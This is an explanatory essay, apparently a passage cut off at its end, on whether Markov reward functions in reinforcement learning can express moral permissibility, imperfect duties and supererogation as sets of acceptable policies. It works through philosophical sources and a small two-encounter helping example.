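# Moral permissibility and supererogation as sets of acceptable policies

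## Moral categories, policies and reward

Many moral theories classify acts as forbidden, required or optional. Some optional acts are supererogatory, meaning that they do more good than duty requires. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns from a numerical reward it receives after each step and aims for the largest total. These totals rank every way of behaving from lowest to highest. The question is whether a reward that produces such a ranking can also reproduce these moral categories.

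Ranking policies may be compatible with dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A ranking can contain ties, and we can count every policy above some threshold as acceptable. But reward can't produce every ranking, because it is assigned to single steps and policies are ranked by adding up those rewards. If a moral theory's verdicts depend on how the steps fit together, no reward function may match them.

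### Duty and what lies beyond it

An act is forbidden if doing it is wrong, and permitted otherwise. It is obligatory if not doing it is wrong, and optional if it is neither forbidden nor obligatory.

Moral philosophers long sorted acts into duties, wrongs, and permitted acts of no particular moral interest. J. O. Urmson attacked that scheme in a 1958 essay, "Saints and Heroes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) dates the modern debate from that essay, although Urmson hardly used the word "supererogation". Pybus's 1982 reply, also titled *'Saints and Heroes'*, sets out Urmson's two main cases. In one, a doctor volunteers to give medical aid in a plague-ridden city. In the other, a soldier throws himself on a live grenade to save the people around him. Urmson concluded that these acts are not duties, because nobody could reproach the doctors who stayed at home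 or tell the other soldiers that they should have jumped. The acts are clearly not wrong either. Urmson wanted a further category for them, because the doctor and the soldier deserve moral praise and someone who does a merely permitted thing does not.

Supererogatory acts need not be heroic. Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, describes someone who has to give another person bad news and may do it by email or face to face. The recipient would much rather hear it in person, but that is harder for the person giving it. Both options are permissible, and going in person is morally better.

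Benn suggests in a note that a supererogatory act is good in the sense of being better than some permitted alternative. An act is then supererogatory if it is permitted and morally better than another permitted option. Being optional is not enough, since a borrower who owes £5 may repay it with a note or with coins, and neither goes beyond duty because neither is morally better. The alternative must also be permitted. Keeping a promise is usually better than breaking it, but breaking it is forbidden, so the person who keeps it has only done what was owed. Where a permitted alternative exists, the better act cannot be obligatory. An act that is permitted but not supererogatory, like sending the email, is merely permitted.

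In another of Benn's cases, someone promises to give £100 and then gives £200. The gift both fulfils a duty and exceeds it. One could divide the gift into £100 of duty and £100 extra, but one cannot divide the visit in the bad news case this way, because no part of it was the required part. One has to compare the whole visit with the whole alternative. The formal work below also compares complete alternatives, in this case entire rules of conduct.

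Philosophers disagree about what else belongs in the definition. Benn adds that a supererogatory act must cost the agent more, or risk costing more, than the least costly permitted act. Suppose a person finds £20 with no obvious owner and is allowed to keep it all. Giving £10 of it to charity has a cost in this sense, even though the person ends up £10 better off. Other writers require an altruistic intention, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably no strict formal definition will capture the idea. The lean version is a sensible place to start for the question about reward, because most of the richer accounts keep its core, a permitted act that is better than a permitted alternative, and add conditions to it.

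Pybus argues that nothing is supererogatory. In her view, to praise the soldier who jumps on a grenade morally is to say that people ought to be like him, and anyone who admires a moral ideal but feels no obligation to pursue it is confused. She thinks everyone ought to have the courage behind the act, but not that everyone should jump on grenades, which would defeat the purpose. An agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping, she holds, shows as much courage as the soldier. She also grants that not every doctor has to go to the plague city, so she disagrees with Urmson partly about whether duty attaches to acts or to character.

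A more direct argument derives duty from goodness. If an act is the best one available, the reasons for doing it outweigh the reasons for doing anything else, so not doing it is a moral failing. One can read classical utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the most happiness overall, in this way. On such a theory, sorting acts into permitted and wrong is almost the same as ranking them, because only the acts at the top of the ranking are permitted. Theories on which an agent may choose among options that differ in moral worth are harder to represent with reward.

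### Environments, policies and values

Formal work on reward starts from an environment that does not yet include a reward. The environment consists of a set of states (possible situations), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a start state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1, usually written γ. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) call this a controlled Markov process in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) calls it an "MDP model", after the Markov decision process (MDP) that results from adding a reward.

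A policy is a rule for behaving in an environment. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state, so an agent following it might help a stranger half the time.

A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state, the action taken there and the next state. If an agent takes the same action in the same state and reaches the same next state, it gets the same reward, whatever it did before.

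The value of a policy is the total reward that an agent following it can expect from the start state, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor. If r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second and so on, then

V(policy) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, so more than one policy can be optimal.

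### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated what the field now calls the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas explored whether rewards govern people's sense of right and wrong. Someone might pick up litter, for instance, partly because others approve. That is a psychological question about where moral behaviour comes from. The question here is only whether a reward can reproduce the verdicts of a given moral theory. Rewards could govern people's moral sense even if none reproduced those verdicts, and the reverse is also possible.

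Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, meaning sequences of what the agent observes and does, and between lotteries over histories. A Markov reward can represent the preference exactly when it meets five conditions. Four come from the classical theory of expected utility:

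- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Ties are allowed.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a gamble between an apple and chocolate to the same gamble between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

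Under the fifth condition, which concerns time, adding the same experience to the start of two histories changes the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. This factor serves as the discount, which in this account may vary from one experience to another.

The fifth condition is needed because the reward must be Markov. If the reward could depend on the whole history, the first four conditions would be enough, because the reward at each step could be the change in the utility of the agent's history. Bowling and his co-authors point out that computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past. Abel and colleagues give two more reasons to use Markov rewards. The number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes history-based rewards a poor target for learning, and the field normally uses Markov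 rewards.

Completeness looks like the most awkward condition for ethics. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the possibility that happiness and justice are not comparable, in which case no complete preference covers both. Bowling and colleagues note that being indifferent between two things differs from having no preference about them. Permission differs from both. A theory that permits both the email and the visit may rank them equally, rank one above the other, or leave them unranked. Any reward settles the comparison, because it gives the two courses of action values that are either equal or unequal.

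### What a task is and how reward expresses it

Bowling's conditions apply to goals already expressed as a preference over histories. A sorting of conduct into acceptable and unacceptable is not expressed that way, and the approach of Abel and colleagues fits it better. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. They separate the question of what the task is, as Alice conceives it, from the question of what signal would convey it to Bob, and they propose that reward is an answer only to the second. Alice can think of the task however she likes, perhaps knowing far more about the world than Bob can perceive, and then look for a reward whose values are consistent with it.

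For moral theories, it seems right to settle the verdicts first, on whatever grounds the theory gives, and then look for a reward that expresses them. If the search fails, that shows a limit on what rewards can express and does not count against the theory. The approach also sets learning aside. Rewards often help an agent find good behaviour sooner, but a reward that expressed a morality perfectly might still be very hard to learn from.

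A common way to specify a task is to name the best policy. Abel and colleagues consider this too limited, and they illustrate the problem with a small grid that has a goal in one square and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking into the fire and standing still forever are both non-optimal, and the specification doesn't distinguish between them. A moral theory has to distinguish between cases like these, because it is often permissible to fall short of the best but usually impermissible to do harm.

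They therefore study three richer kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The first is the closest to a list of what is permitted. It is any non-empty set of deterministic policies for a given environment, and all policies outside the set are unacceptable. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe it as a preference with only two classes, good and bad.

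Abel and Ho also explain why it makes sense to judge a reward function by the policies it favours. A single reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's value but leaves the order of the policies unchanged, so the two sets of numbers have the same meaning. We still need to define when an order fits a set of acceptable policies. The definition can require all acceptable policies to tie for the highest value, or only that each of them have a higher value than every unacceptable one, and the choice matters a good deal.

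### Two encounters

A very small example is enough to test these ideas. An agent meets one person in need and then another, and each time it either helps (h) or does not (n). The environment has two states, one for each meeting, and ends after the second. It is deterministic, and the second meeting happens regardless of what the agent does at the first. The discount factor is 0.9.

Two actions in each of two states make four deterministic policies: hh, hn, nh and nn, where hn helps the first person but not the second. A Markov reward for this environment reduces to four numbers, one for each action at each meeting. A policy's value is the number for its first action plus 0.9 times the number for its second. The second meeting is the same state whether or not the agent helped at the first, so the reward there cannot depend on that earlier choice.

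Suppose the agent gets 1 for each act of help and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh | helps | helps | 1 + 0.9 × 1 | 1.9 |
| hn | helps | does not | 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 1 |
| nh | does not | helps | 0 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| nn | does not | does not | 0 + 0.9 × 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises this reward helps both people. The other policies are mostly ranked as one would expect, with more help above less, but hn scores 0.1 higher than nh. This gap comes entirely from discounting, and few moral theories would rank helping one of two equally needy strangers above helping the other. Setting the reward for help at the second meeting to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, removes the gap and gives values of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

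People who agree that more help is better can still disagree about which policies are acceptable. On a strict view, the agent must help whenever it meets someone in need, so hh is the only acceptable policy. On another view, it must help at least once but may choose when. This is a simple imperfect duty, which is as binding as any other duty but leaves some choice in how to fulfill it. The acceptable policies are then hh, hn and nh, and helping both people is supererogatory because it is better than helping one, which is also permitted. On a third view, helping strangers is admirable but never required, so all four policies are acceptable, including nn.

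## From verdicts on acts to sets of policies

Most moral rules concern single acts, such as keeping a promise or refusing to help. A policy covers every state the agent might be in, so we need a way to turn verdicts on acts into a verdict on the whole policy. The simplest way is to list the permitted acts in each state and count a policy as acceptable if it always chooses from the list for that state. If helping the second person is a duty and helping the first is optional, the list for the first meeting contains h and n, the list for the second contains only h, and the acceptable policies are hh and nh.

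Anyone who applies this test has to decide how to treat chance, and what to do about states that a policy never reaches.

### Chance and unreached states

Suppose the second meeting happens only one time in a hundred. An agent following hn then has a 1% chance of refusing help it owes. This makes hn unacceptable under a strict test that allows no chance of such a refusal, but acceptable under a tolerant test with a limit of, say, 5%.

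A policy can pass the strict test as long as every state has at least one permitted act, because a deterministic policy leads to a forbidden act only if it assigns that act to some state. The test would be far too severe if it applied to bad outcomes instead of forbidden acts, since almost anything an agent does carries some chance of harm. The philosopher Douglas Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, describes a golfer who slices about half his shots whatever he tries. A demon will kill everyone if he tees off and slices, and will give everyone a tiny reward if he tees off and doesn't. Portmore argues that "teeing off without slicing" is not one of the golfer's options, because he can't control whether he slices. He can only tee off or not, and teeing off is wrong because it is too risky. A policy likewise specifies only the agent's actions. The transition probabilities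 determine how likely each outcome is, so the risk of harm should count in judging whether an act is permitted.

A tolerant test can merge separate duties into a weaker one that no one intended. Suppose two emergencies each have a 3% chance of arising, they cannot both arise, and the agent has a duty to help in either. With a 5% limit on the chance of wrongdoing, the agent may plan to refuse in one emergency but not in both, because that would raise the chance to 6%. The agent therefore only has to be ready to help in at least one of them. The strict test keeps the duties separate, so it seems better for stating a theory whose duties have no exceptions. A limit makes more sense for judging an agent that nobody expects to be perfect.

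Randomness in the agent's own choices raises the same question. An agent that tosses a coin at each meeting refuses the second person half the time. Abel and colleagues avoid this case by allowing only deterministic policies in their sets, but the environment can still be random.

A policy has to name an action even for states that the agent never reaches by following it. Suppose that helping the first person takes all day, so the agent meets the second person only after refusing the first. The policies hh and hn then produce the same behaviour, although hn includes an instruction to refuse the second person. Someone interested in character might judge hn worse for that instruction.

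No reward can rank hh and hn differently. Abel and colleagues judge a reward by the value of each policy from the start state, and a state that a policy never reaches contributes nothing to its value, so hh and hn have equal values under every reward. A designer who wants to express a morality through reward therefore has to ignore unreached states, or change the environment so that every state has some chance of arising.

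### Four patterns of duty

In the original example both meetings always happen, so neither problem comes up and we can look at the patterns themselves. Four duties each produce a different set.

| Duty | Acceptable policies | Unacceptable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Help the second person | hh, nh | hn, nn |
| Help at least once | hh, hn, nh | nn |
| Treat both people alike | hh, nn | hn, nh |
| Help exactly one person | hn, nh | hh, nn |

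The duty to help the second person is a perfect duty, which fixes what the agent must do and when. The agent might have promised that person help. The duty to help at least once is the imperfect duty described earlier. A duty to treat people alike might bind an official who must waive a fee for both applicants or for neither. The duty to help exactly one could arise if the agent has enough to help both strangers but owes its dependants whatever is left after helping one.

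Some Kantians would object to calling hh supererogatory under the imperfect duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant sometimes defines an imperfect duty as a duty to adopt an end, such as other people's welfare, and on that reading performing many acts of charity does not exceed the duty. The objection doesn't apply here because this duty requires a number of acts, which an agent can exceed. Under the duty to help exactly one, nothing is supererogatory if the two strangers have equal claims. Helping both does more for strangers, but the duty forbids it.

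Of the four duties, only the duty to help the second person can be expressed as lists of permitted acts. Under each of the other three, some acceptable policy helps the first person and another does not, and the same is true of the second person. Both lists therefore contain h and n, and choosing freely from them allows all four policies. A theory on which helping is never required has the same lists, so we can't tell these moralities apart if we know only which acts are permitted.

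A case from medicine has the same form as the duty to help exactly one. A patient needs either of two drugs, but both together would be lethal, so the doctor may give either but not both. *Portmore on Possibilism*, a 2009 blog post, reports that Portmore uses this case to argue that a moral theory must assess sequences of acts as well as single acts, but disputes that the case supports him. One could reply that once the doctor has given the first drug, giving the other is a wrong act in the new circumstances. That reply works if the doctor's situation includes a record of what the patient has already had. In the helping example, the agent has no such record at the second meeting and can satisfy the duty only by settling on a suitable policy in advance.

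### The least one can do

A set of acceptable policies separates the permitted from the forbidden but doesn't show which permitted policies go beyond duty. The philosopher Paul McNamara adds this distinction in a scheme he defended in *Making room for going beyond the call* (1996) and later work. In *Supererogation, Inside and Out*, he starts with all the ways things could go, given what the agent is able to do, and picks out the acceptable ones. He then ranks these by how much moral good the agent's actions produce, allowing ties. The lowest level of this ranking is the least the agent can do.

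In McNamara's example, someone has to give another person delicate and troubling information. Email is the least they can do, a phone call is better and a visit is best. They must pass on the information, and they ought to do it in person. Calling and visiting both go beyond the call of duty. McNamara thinks moral philosophers have often confused "must" with "ought". The two differ here because "must" concerns all the acceptable options, while "ought" concerns only the best of them.

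McNamara ranks possible worlds, but he notes that complete courses of action would also work, so we can apply his scheme to policies. Suppose there is a duty to help at least once, and that hn and nh are equally good.

| Status | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | True of every acceptable policy | Helping at least once |
| Part of the least one can do | True of every policy at the lowest acceptable level | Helping exactly one person |
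| Beyond the call | True of some acceptable policy, but of none at the lowest level | Helping both |
| What one ought to do | True of every policy at the highest level | Helping both |
| Permissibly suboptimal | True of some acceptable policy, but of none at the highest level | Helping exactly one person |

Helping the first person is optional on this scheme, but it is not beyond the call, because hn includes it and hn is on the lowest acceptable level. The same is true of helping the second. Only helping both goes beyond duty, so neither act can be singled out as the extra one. Helping the first person is not indifferent either. McNamara calls an act indifferent only if the agent can reach every acceptable level with or without it, and here the agent cannot reach the top level without helping the first person.

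A whole policy is beyond the call exactly when it is permitted and better than some permitted alternative. McNamara reserves "supererogatory" for acts that are also praiseworthy and that the agent could omit without blame. In one of his cases, a man who always does the bare minimum has promised 14 pounds of wheat, misremembers and hands over 15. He has done more than he had to but deserves no praise. Someone who does only the minimum can also deserve praise, like a soldier who holds the less exposed of two permitted positions under heavy attack. A policy specifies what an agent does but not why, so a reward that ranks policies could at most capture what is beyond the call.

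McNamara ranks only the acceptable alternatives. His scheme does not require every forbidden alternative to be worse than the least one can do, and under some moral theories, not all of them are. Such a theory might forbid breaking a promise even when breaking it would do more good than the least valuable way of keeping it. A ranking by reward has to rank the forbidden policies as well.

### Permission for whole courses of action

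Portmore gives a reason for starting with complete courses of action and deriving verdicts on acts from them. One option entails another if the agent can't do the first without doing the second, as baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie. A maximal option is, roughly, one that no other option entails. It specifies everything the agent could settle. Portmore's view, maximalism, has two parts:

- A maximal option is permitted if it has whatever feature makes options right, such as producing the best outcome or respecting everyone's rights.
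- Any other option is permitted if some permitted maximal option entails it.

He contrasts maximalism with the more usual view, which he calls omnism, on which every option must itself pass the test for rightness. Omnism can impose conflicting requirements. Suppose a doctor can give a patient the proper dose of a drug, an improper dose that would kill him, or nothing. The proper dose would be best, but the doctor hates the patient and would give the lethal dose if she injected him. If we test each option by its consequences, she must give the proper dose, but she must also not inject him, because injecting him would kill him. She can't do both. Under maximalism, we test only the complete options. Injecting the patient is permitted because it is part of injecting him properly, and the lethal injection remains forbidden.

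This fits sets of acceptable policies well. A policy is close to a maximal option, and an act is permitted in a state if some acceptable policy reaches the state and chooses the act there. Under the duty to help at least once, refusing the first person is permitted because nh is acceptable, and refusing the second is permitted because hn is, but it doesn't follow that refusing both is permitted. The lists of permitted acts that failed to separate the patterns are correct, but they have to be derived from the set of acceptable policies, and different sets can give the same lists.

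The best-known objection to this view comes from a case by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it. If he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. Maximalism permits him to accept, because accepting is part of the best option, which is to accept and write. Critics think this is wrong because accepting would lead to the worst outcome.

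Portmore replies that the case is under-described. If the professor could make himself write the review by firmly resolving now to do so, he should accept the invitation and resolve to write. If nothing he does now would get the review written, then accepting and writing is not among his options, and he should decline. This answers the objection only if an agent's options depend on what the agent can now ensure, and some philosophers count a future act as an option even when the agent cannot now ensure it. They would still have to explain why the professor may accept when nothing he can do now will stop him from letting everyone down.

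The designer of an environment faces the same choice. If the professor controls whether he writes, writing is one of the actions his policy covers. If he doesn't, his later delay belongs in the transition probabilities, and his policy covers only whether to accept. The set of acceptable policies depends on which model the designer chooses, and no reward can settle that choice.

Portmore's maximal options also include the intentions an agent forms, not just its actions. He supports this with a case adapted from Johan Gustafsson, in which an agent who takes two boxes gets either $1,001,001 or $1,001, depending on whether it had formed the intention to take both before it knew what they might contain. A policy can include forming an intention only if the designer treats that as an action.

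### Right and wrong without degrees

Even with the right set of policies, one might doubt that a number could stand for permission at all. The philosopher Selim Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, separates deontic categories, such as required, permitted and forbidden, from evaluative ones, such as good, bad and better. He lists five differences:

- Duality: an act is required exactly when not doing it is not permitted. Goodness has no such partner, since doing something and not doing it can both be good.
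- Opposites: "forbidden" just means not permitted, but "bad" means more than not good.
- Gradability: one act can be better than another, but no act is more permitted than another.
- Neutrality: something can be neither good nor bad but in between. A merely permitted act is not halfway between required and forbidden.
- Alternatives: whether an act is permitted depends on what else the agent could do. How good it is does not.

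Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, apply these differences to reinforcement learning, although their table reverses the last one. They ask which moral categories apply to which parts of the system. Policies can be right or wrong, and so can an action in a state, depending on whether it belongs to the best policy. Because a reward signal comes in degrees, it can't be right or wrong, and at most it measures how good something is in some respect or how strong a reason there is for it. They think even this fits poorly, because people usually have several kinds of reason. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy, while a run is uncomfortable but healthy, and a single number doesn't show how much each consideration contributed.

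In *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, Sinhababu (2018) argues that right and wrong vary on a continuous scale. If so, a policy's value might measure how right it is. But a theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden would still need a cutoff on that scale.

Knoks and Slavkovik are right that a reward is not itself a permission. But a threshold can turn a ranking into permissions, as a pass mark turns exam marks into passes and fails. Berker makes a related point about consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what is right. On its most natural reading, what is required depends on what is best, but being required and being best remain different categories. Reward could likewise provide a ranking, which a separate rule would turn into verdicts.

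That rule has to use the order of the policies, not the sign of the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik call an action good if its reward is positive, bad if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. But if we subtract 2 from every reward in the two-encounter example, helping earns −1 and refusing earns −2. The values of hh, hn, nh and nn become −1.9, −2.8, −2.9 and −3.8. An agent maximising this reward behaves as before, but every act of help now counts as bad. Nor can a reward of zero mark an act as merely permitted.

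Knoks and Slavkovik's own rule, that the right policy is the one with the highest moral reward, leaves too little room for optional good acts. If the visit has a higher reward than the email, only the visit is right. If their rewards are equal, they no longer reflect that the visit is better. Setting a threshold for acceptable rewards can permit both acts while still ranking the visit higher, but no threshold will produce the duty to treat both people alike or the duty to help exactly one.

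## Rewards that make every permitted policy equally good

One way to fit a reward to a set of acceptable policies is to make every acceptable policy optimal and give every other policy a lower value. A reward that does this meets the equal criterion, which Abel and colleagues treat as the standard test. They also define a looser test, the range criterion, which allows acceptable policies to differ in value.

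The equal criterion suits the idea of permission in one respect, because an agent that maximises a reward meeting it always does something permitted and gets no more reward for one permitted policy than for another. This also means that the reward can't reflect moral differences among permitted policies, such as the one between the email and the visit. A reward that correctly separated permitted from forbidden policies would still be worth having, but such a reward exists only for some sets of permitted policies.

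### Lists of allowed actions

Suppose that each state has a list of one or more allowed actions, and that a policy is acceptable if it always keeps to the lists. One reward function for this set gives 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. Every acceptable policy then has a value of 0. A policy that departs from the lists loses 1, discounted, each time it does so, which puts its value below 0.

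Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when each state has a fixed, non-empty list of allowed actions and the set contains every policy that keeps to these lists. Abel and colleagues had given only examples of sets that fail, though they suspected that a precise description of all such cases was possible. The theorem provides that description for the equal criterion.

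The reward of 0 and −1 proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, start with any Markov reward at all. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest total an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. In each state, list the actions with the highest Q*. An action off the list has a shortfall, the gap between its Q* and the highest one in that state. A policy's value falls below the optimum by the sum of its shortfalls:

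optimal value − V(policy) = sum over all s and a of (discounted expected number of times the policy takes a in s) × (shortfall of a in s)

No term in this sum is negative, so a policy is optimal exactly when it never takes an action with a shortfall, which means it takes only listed actions. The optimal policies for any reward therefore have the form that the theorem describes.

The argument works because Q* depends only on the state and the action. In a given state, Q* is the same whether or not the agent has already helped someone. So if two policies are optimal, any policy that follows one in some states and the other in the rest is also optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of the task of always going in the same direction. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is going left in some states and right in others.

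The theorem also covers stochastic policies. A policy that randomises is optimal if every action it might take is on the list, whatever the probabilities. No reward can make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because always playing rock would be just as good. The same problem affects a moral duty to hold a fair lottery, say between two patients with equal claims to a single dose of medicine. If choosing at random is optimal, so is always giving the dose to the first patient. A designer can avoid this by making the lottery itself an action and letting the transition probabilities determine who gets the dose.

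The theorem needs one adjustment if we judge policies from the start state, because a policy then loses nothing by choosing an unlisted action in a state it never reaches. The optimal policies are those that choose only listed actions in every state they reach. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) defines admissible policies this way.

In the earlier version of the helping example, the agent meets the second person only after refusing the first. Suppose the lists allow either act at the first meeting but only helping at the second. An agent following hn never gets the chance to refuse the second person, so hh, hn and nh all have a value of 0, while nn has a value of −0.9. The policies with the highest value are therefore exactly those that satisfy the duty to help at least once. A reward can express that duty here because the agent reaches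 the second meeting only if it has not yet helped.

### The balance identity

In the original example both meetings always happen. Let a(h) and a(n) be the rewards for helping and refusing at the first meeting, and b(h) and b(n) the rewards at the second. Then

V(hh) + V(nn) = a(h) + 0.9 b(h) + a(n) + 0.9 b(n)

V(hn) + V(nh) = a(h) + 0.9 b(n) + a(n) + 0.9 b(h)

The right-hand sides contain the same four terms, so for every Markov reward

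V(hh) + V(nn) = V(hn) + V(nh).

For example, with a reward of 1 for each act of help, both sides equal 1.9. We can use this balance identity to test the four duties. Let M be the highest value of any policy. The equal criterion requires every acceptable policy to have the value M and every other policy to have a lower value.

| Duty | Policies with value M | What the identity then requires | Can a reward express it? |
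|---|---|---|---|
| Help the second person | hh, nh | V(nn) = V(hn) | Yes |
| Help at least once | hh, hn, nh | V(nn) = M | No, nn must be below M |
| Treat both people alike | hh, nn | V(hn) + V(nh) = 2M | No, both must be below M |
| Help exactly one person | hn, nh | V(hh) + V(nn) = 2M | No, both must be below M |

Only the perfect duty has a reward that makes every permitted policy equally good and the others worse. A reward of −1 for refusing the second person and 0 for everything else gives hh and nh a value of 0, and hn and nn a value of −0.9.

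The criterion requires a verdict on every policy, but *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) lets the designer leave some unclassified. A designer who is sure that the agent should help one person, but unsure whether helping both is wrong, could then leave hh out. The reward still couldn't express the duty to help. If hn and nh are both optimal, the values of hh and nn must add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M. Both therefore equal M, so helping nobody is also optimal.

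The four policies form 15 non-empty sets, some of which match none of these duties. Each of the two meetings has three possible lists (help only, refuse only, or both), so 3 × 3 = 9 sets pass. The other six fail: the four sets of three policies and the two pairs whose members differ at both meetings.

### Duties that fit and duties that do not

A moral rule fits the equal criterion if it forbids certain acts in certain states and permits everything else. Duties to keep a particular promise or never to deceive a patient can have this form, provided the state includes the facts that determine whether the act is wrong. Such duties can leave some latitude. For example, a borrower who owes £5 may pay with a note or with coins, and both acts can be permitted in the state in which payment is due.

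The equal criterion can fail when the latitude extends over several states. Under a duty to help sometimes, whether the agent may refuse now depends on what it does at other times. The criterion can't express that unless the state records enough about the agent's earlier conduct. The same problem arises with the duty to treat people alike, although we would not normally call it an imperfect duty.

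A designer who insists on the equal criterion has to distort such a duty by making it either looser or stricter. For the duty to help at least once, the looser version accepts all four policies, including the one that helps nobody. The stricter version requires help at a particular meeting, which turns the imperfect duty into a perfect one. The agent then always does its duty, but it can no longer choose when to help.

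Engineers who work with lists of allowed actions usually take the stricter option. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) studies "multi-strategies", which allow a set of actions in each state. They should allow as many actions as possible while ensuring that any way of choosing among them satisfies a given requirement. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) applies a similar idea to decision support, where a system offers its user several actions in each state and the result must be close to optimal even if the user makes the worst possible choices. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) maximise the number of allowed state-action pairs when the transition probabilities are known only approximately.

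For the duty to help at least once, these methods would keep three of the four acts. They could allow both acts at the first meeting and only helping at the second, or the reverse. This is a reasonable compromise for someone who wants a machine that never violates the duty, but it does not capture the duty exactly, because it forbids a policy that the moral theory permits.

Bowling and colleagues explain the failures in another way, by dividing the counterexamples of Abel and colleagues into two types. In one, the designer's preference concerns states that the agent never reaches. In the other, which they call the entailment type, how desirable an action is depends on what the agent does elsewhere. The duty to help exactly one person is an entailment case, and it violates the fifth condition of Bowling and colleagues, which says that an earlier experience can weaken or cancel a later preference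 but can't reverse it. Under this duty, helping the second person is better than refusing if the agent refused the first, but worse if the agent helped the first. The duty to treat people alike produces the opposite reversal.

The duty to help at least once involves no reversal. Helping the second person is better if the agent refused the first, and makes no difference if the agent helped the first. The discount, which may vary with the experience, can also be 0. Suppose it is 0 after the agent helps the first person and 0.9 after the agent refuses, and that refusing the second person earns −1 while every other act earns 0. Then hh, hn and nh have a value of 0, and nn has a value of −0.9. So a variable discount would be enough to express this imperfect duty. But a discount of 0 gives no weight to anything later, including any other duties the agent might have, so the method works only if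 nothing else that happens afterwards matters.

### Agents that fall slightly short

The equal criterion depends only on which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate consider this a weak standard, because it is often impossible to find an optimal policy in complex environments. They prefer to ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, including those that an imperfect learning method might produce.

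The objection matters for a reward of 0 and −1. Among suboptimal policies, this reward ranks policies by the discounted expected number of forbidden acts, so it treats a small discourtesy and a murder as equally bad. The designer can fix this by giving graver wrongs larger penalties. This doesn't change the set of optimal policies, because any negative number can replace −1.

Rare situations cause a further difficulty. If the second meeting happens only one time in a hundred, refusing help there lowers a policy's value by 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. An agent that settles for any policy within 0.01 of the optimum might therefore refuse. Banihashem and colleagues study such agents, which may choose any deterministic policy whose value is within a fixed distance of the best. Their designer tries to change an existing reward as little as possible while ensuring that every policy the agent might choose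 is admissible and scores well under the original reward.

They prove that finding the smallest change to the reward, or even coming reasonably close to it, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Writing a suitable reward from scratch is easy, so the difficulty comes from having to stay close to the old one. The difficulty disappears in environments where the agent's actions do not affect what happens next, as in the two-encounter example. For these environments they solve a closely related problem exactly. The solution picks one admissible action in each state and rewards it more than the others, by a margin that is larger in rarer states. This removes the rarity problem, but it also removes the agent's latitude, because the reward now steers it towards a single policy.

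### How far the limit extends

Abel and colleagues' main negative result, Theorem 4.1, is that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. This holds for all three of their kinds of task, including sets of acceptable policies. Their proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies take each action in exactly one state, as in a duty to help exactly one person. They add that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not make this task expressible.

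Abel and Ho's informal 2026 restatement of the theorem is too strong. They claim that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. In an environment with a single state, a policy is just a choice of one action, so any non-empty set of policies is a list of allowed actions. A reward of 0 for the actions on the list and −1 for the others expresses that set. This reward also meets the range criterion, which is the one Abel and Ho describe.

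Under the equal criterion, the stronger claim holds once at least two states offer a choice. Suppose the only acceptable policies are two that differ in exactly two states. If both policies reach every state, a policy that follows the first in one of those two states and the second in the other is also optimal, although it is unacceptable. If one policy never reaches some state that offers a choice, changing its action there produces an unacceptable policy with the same value. Only very simple environments, with at most one state that offers a choice, therefore escape the limit, but the original wording, "there exist", is still the accurate one.

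### Finding a reward by linear programming

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It uses linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities.

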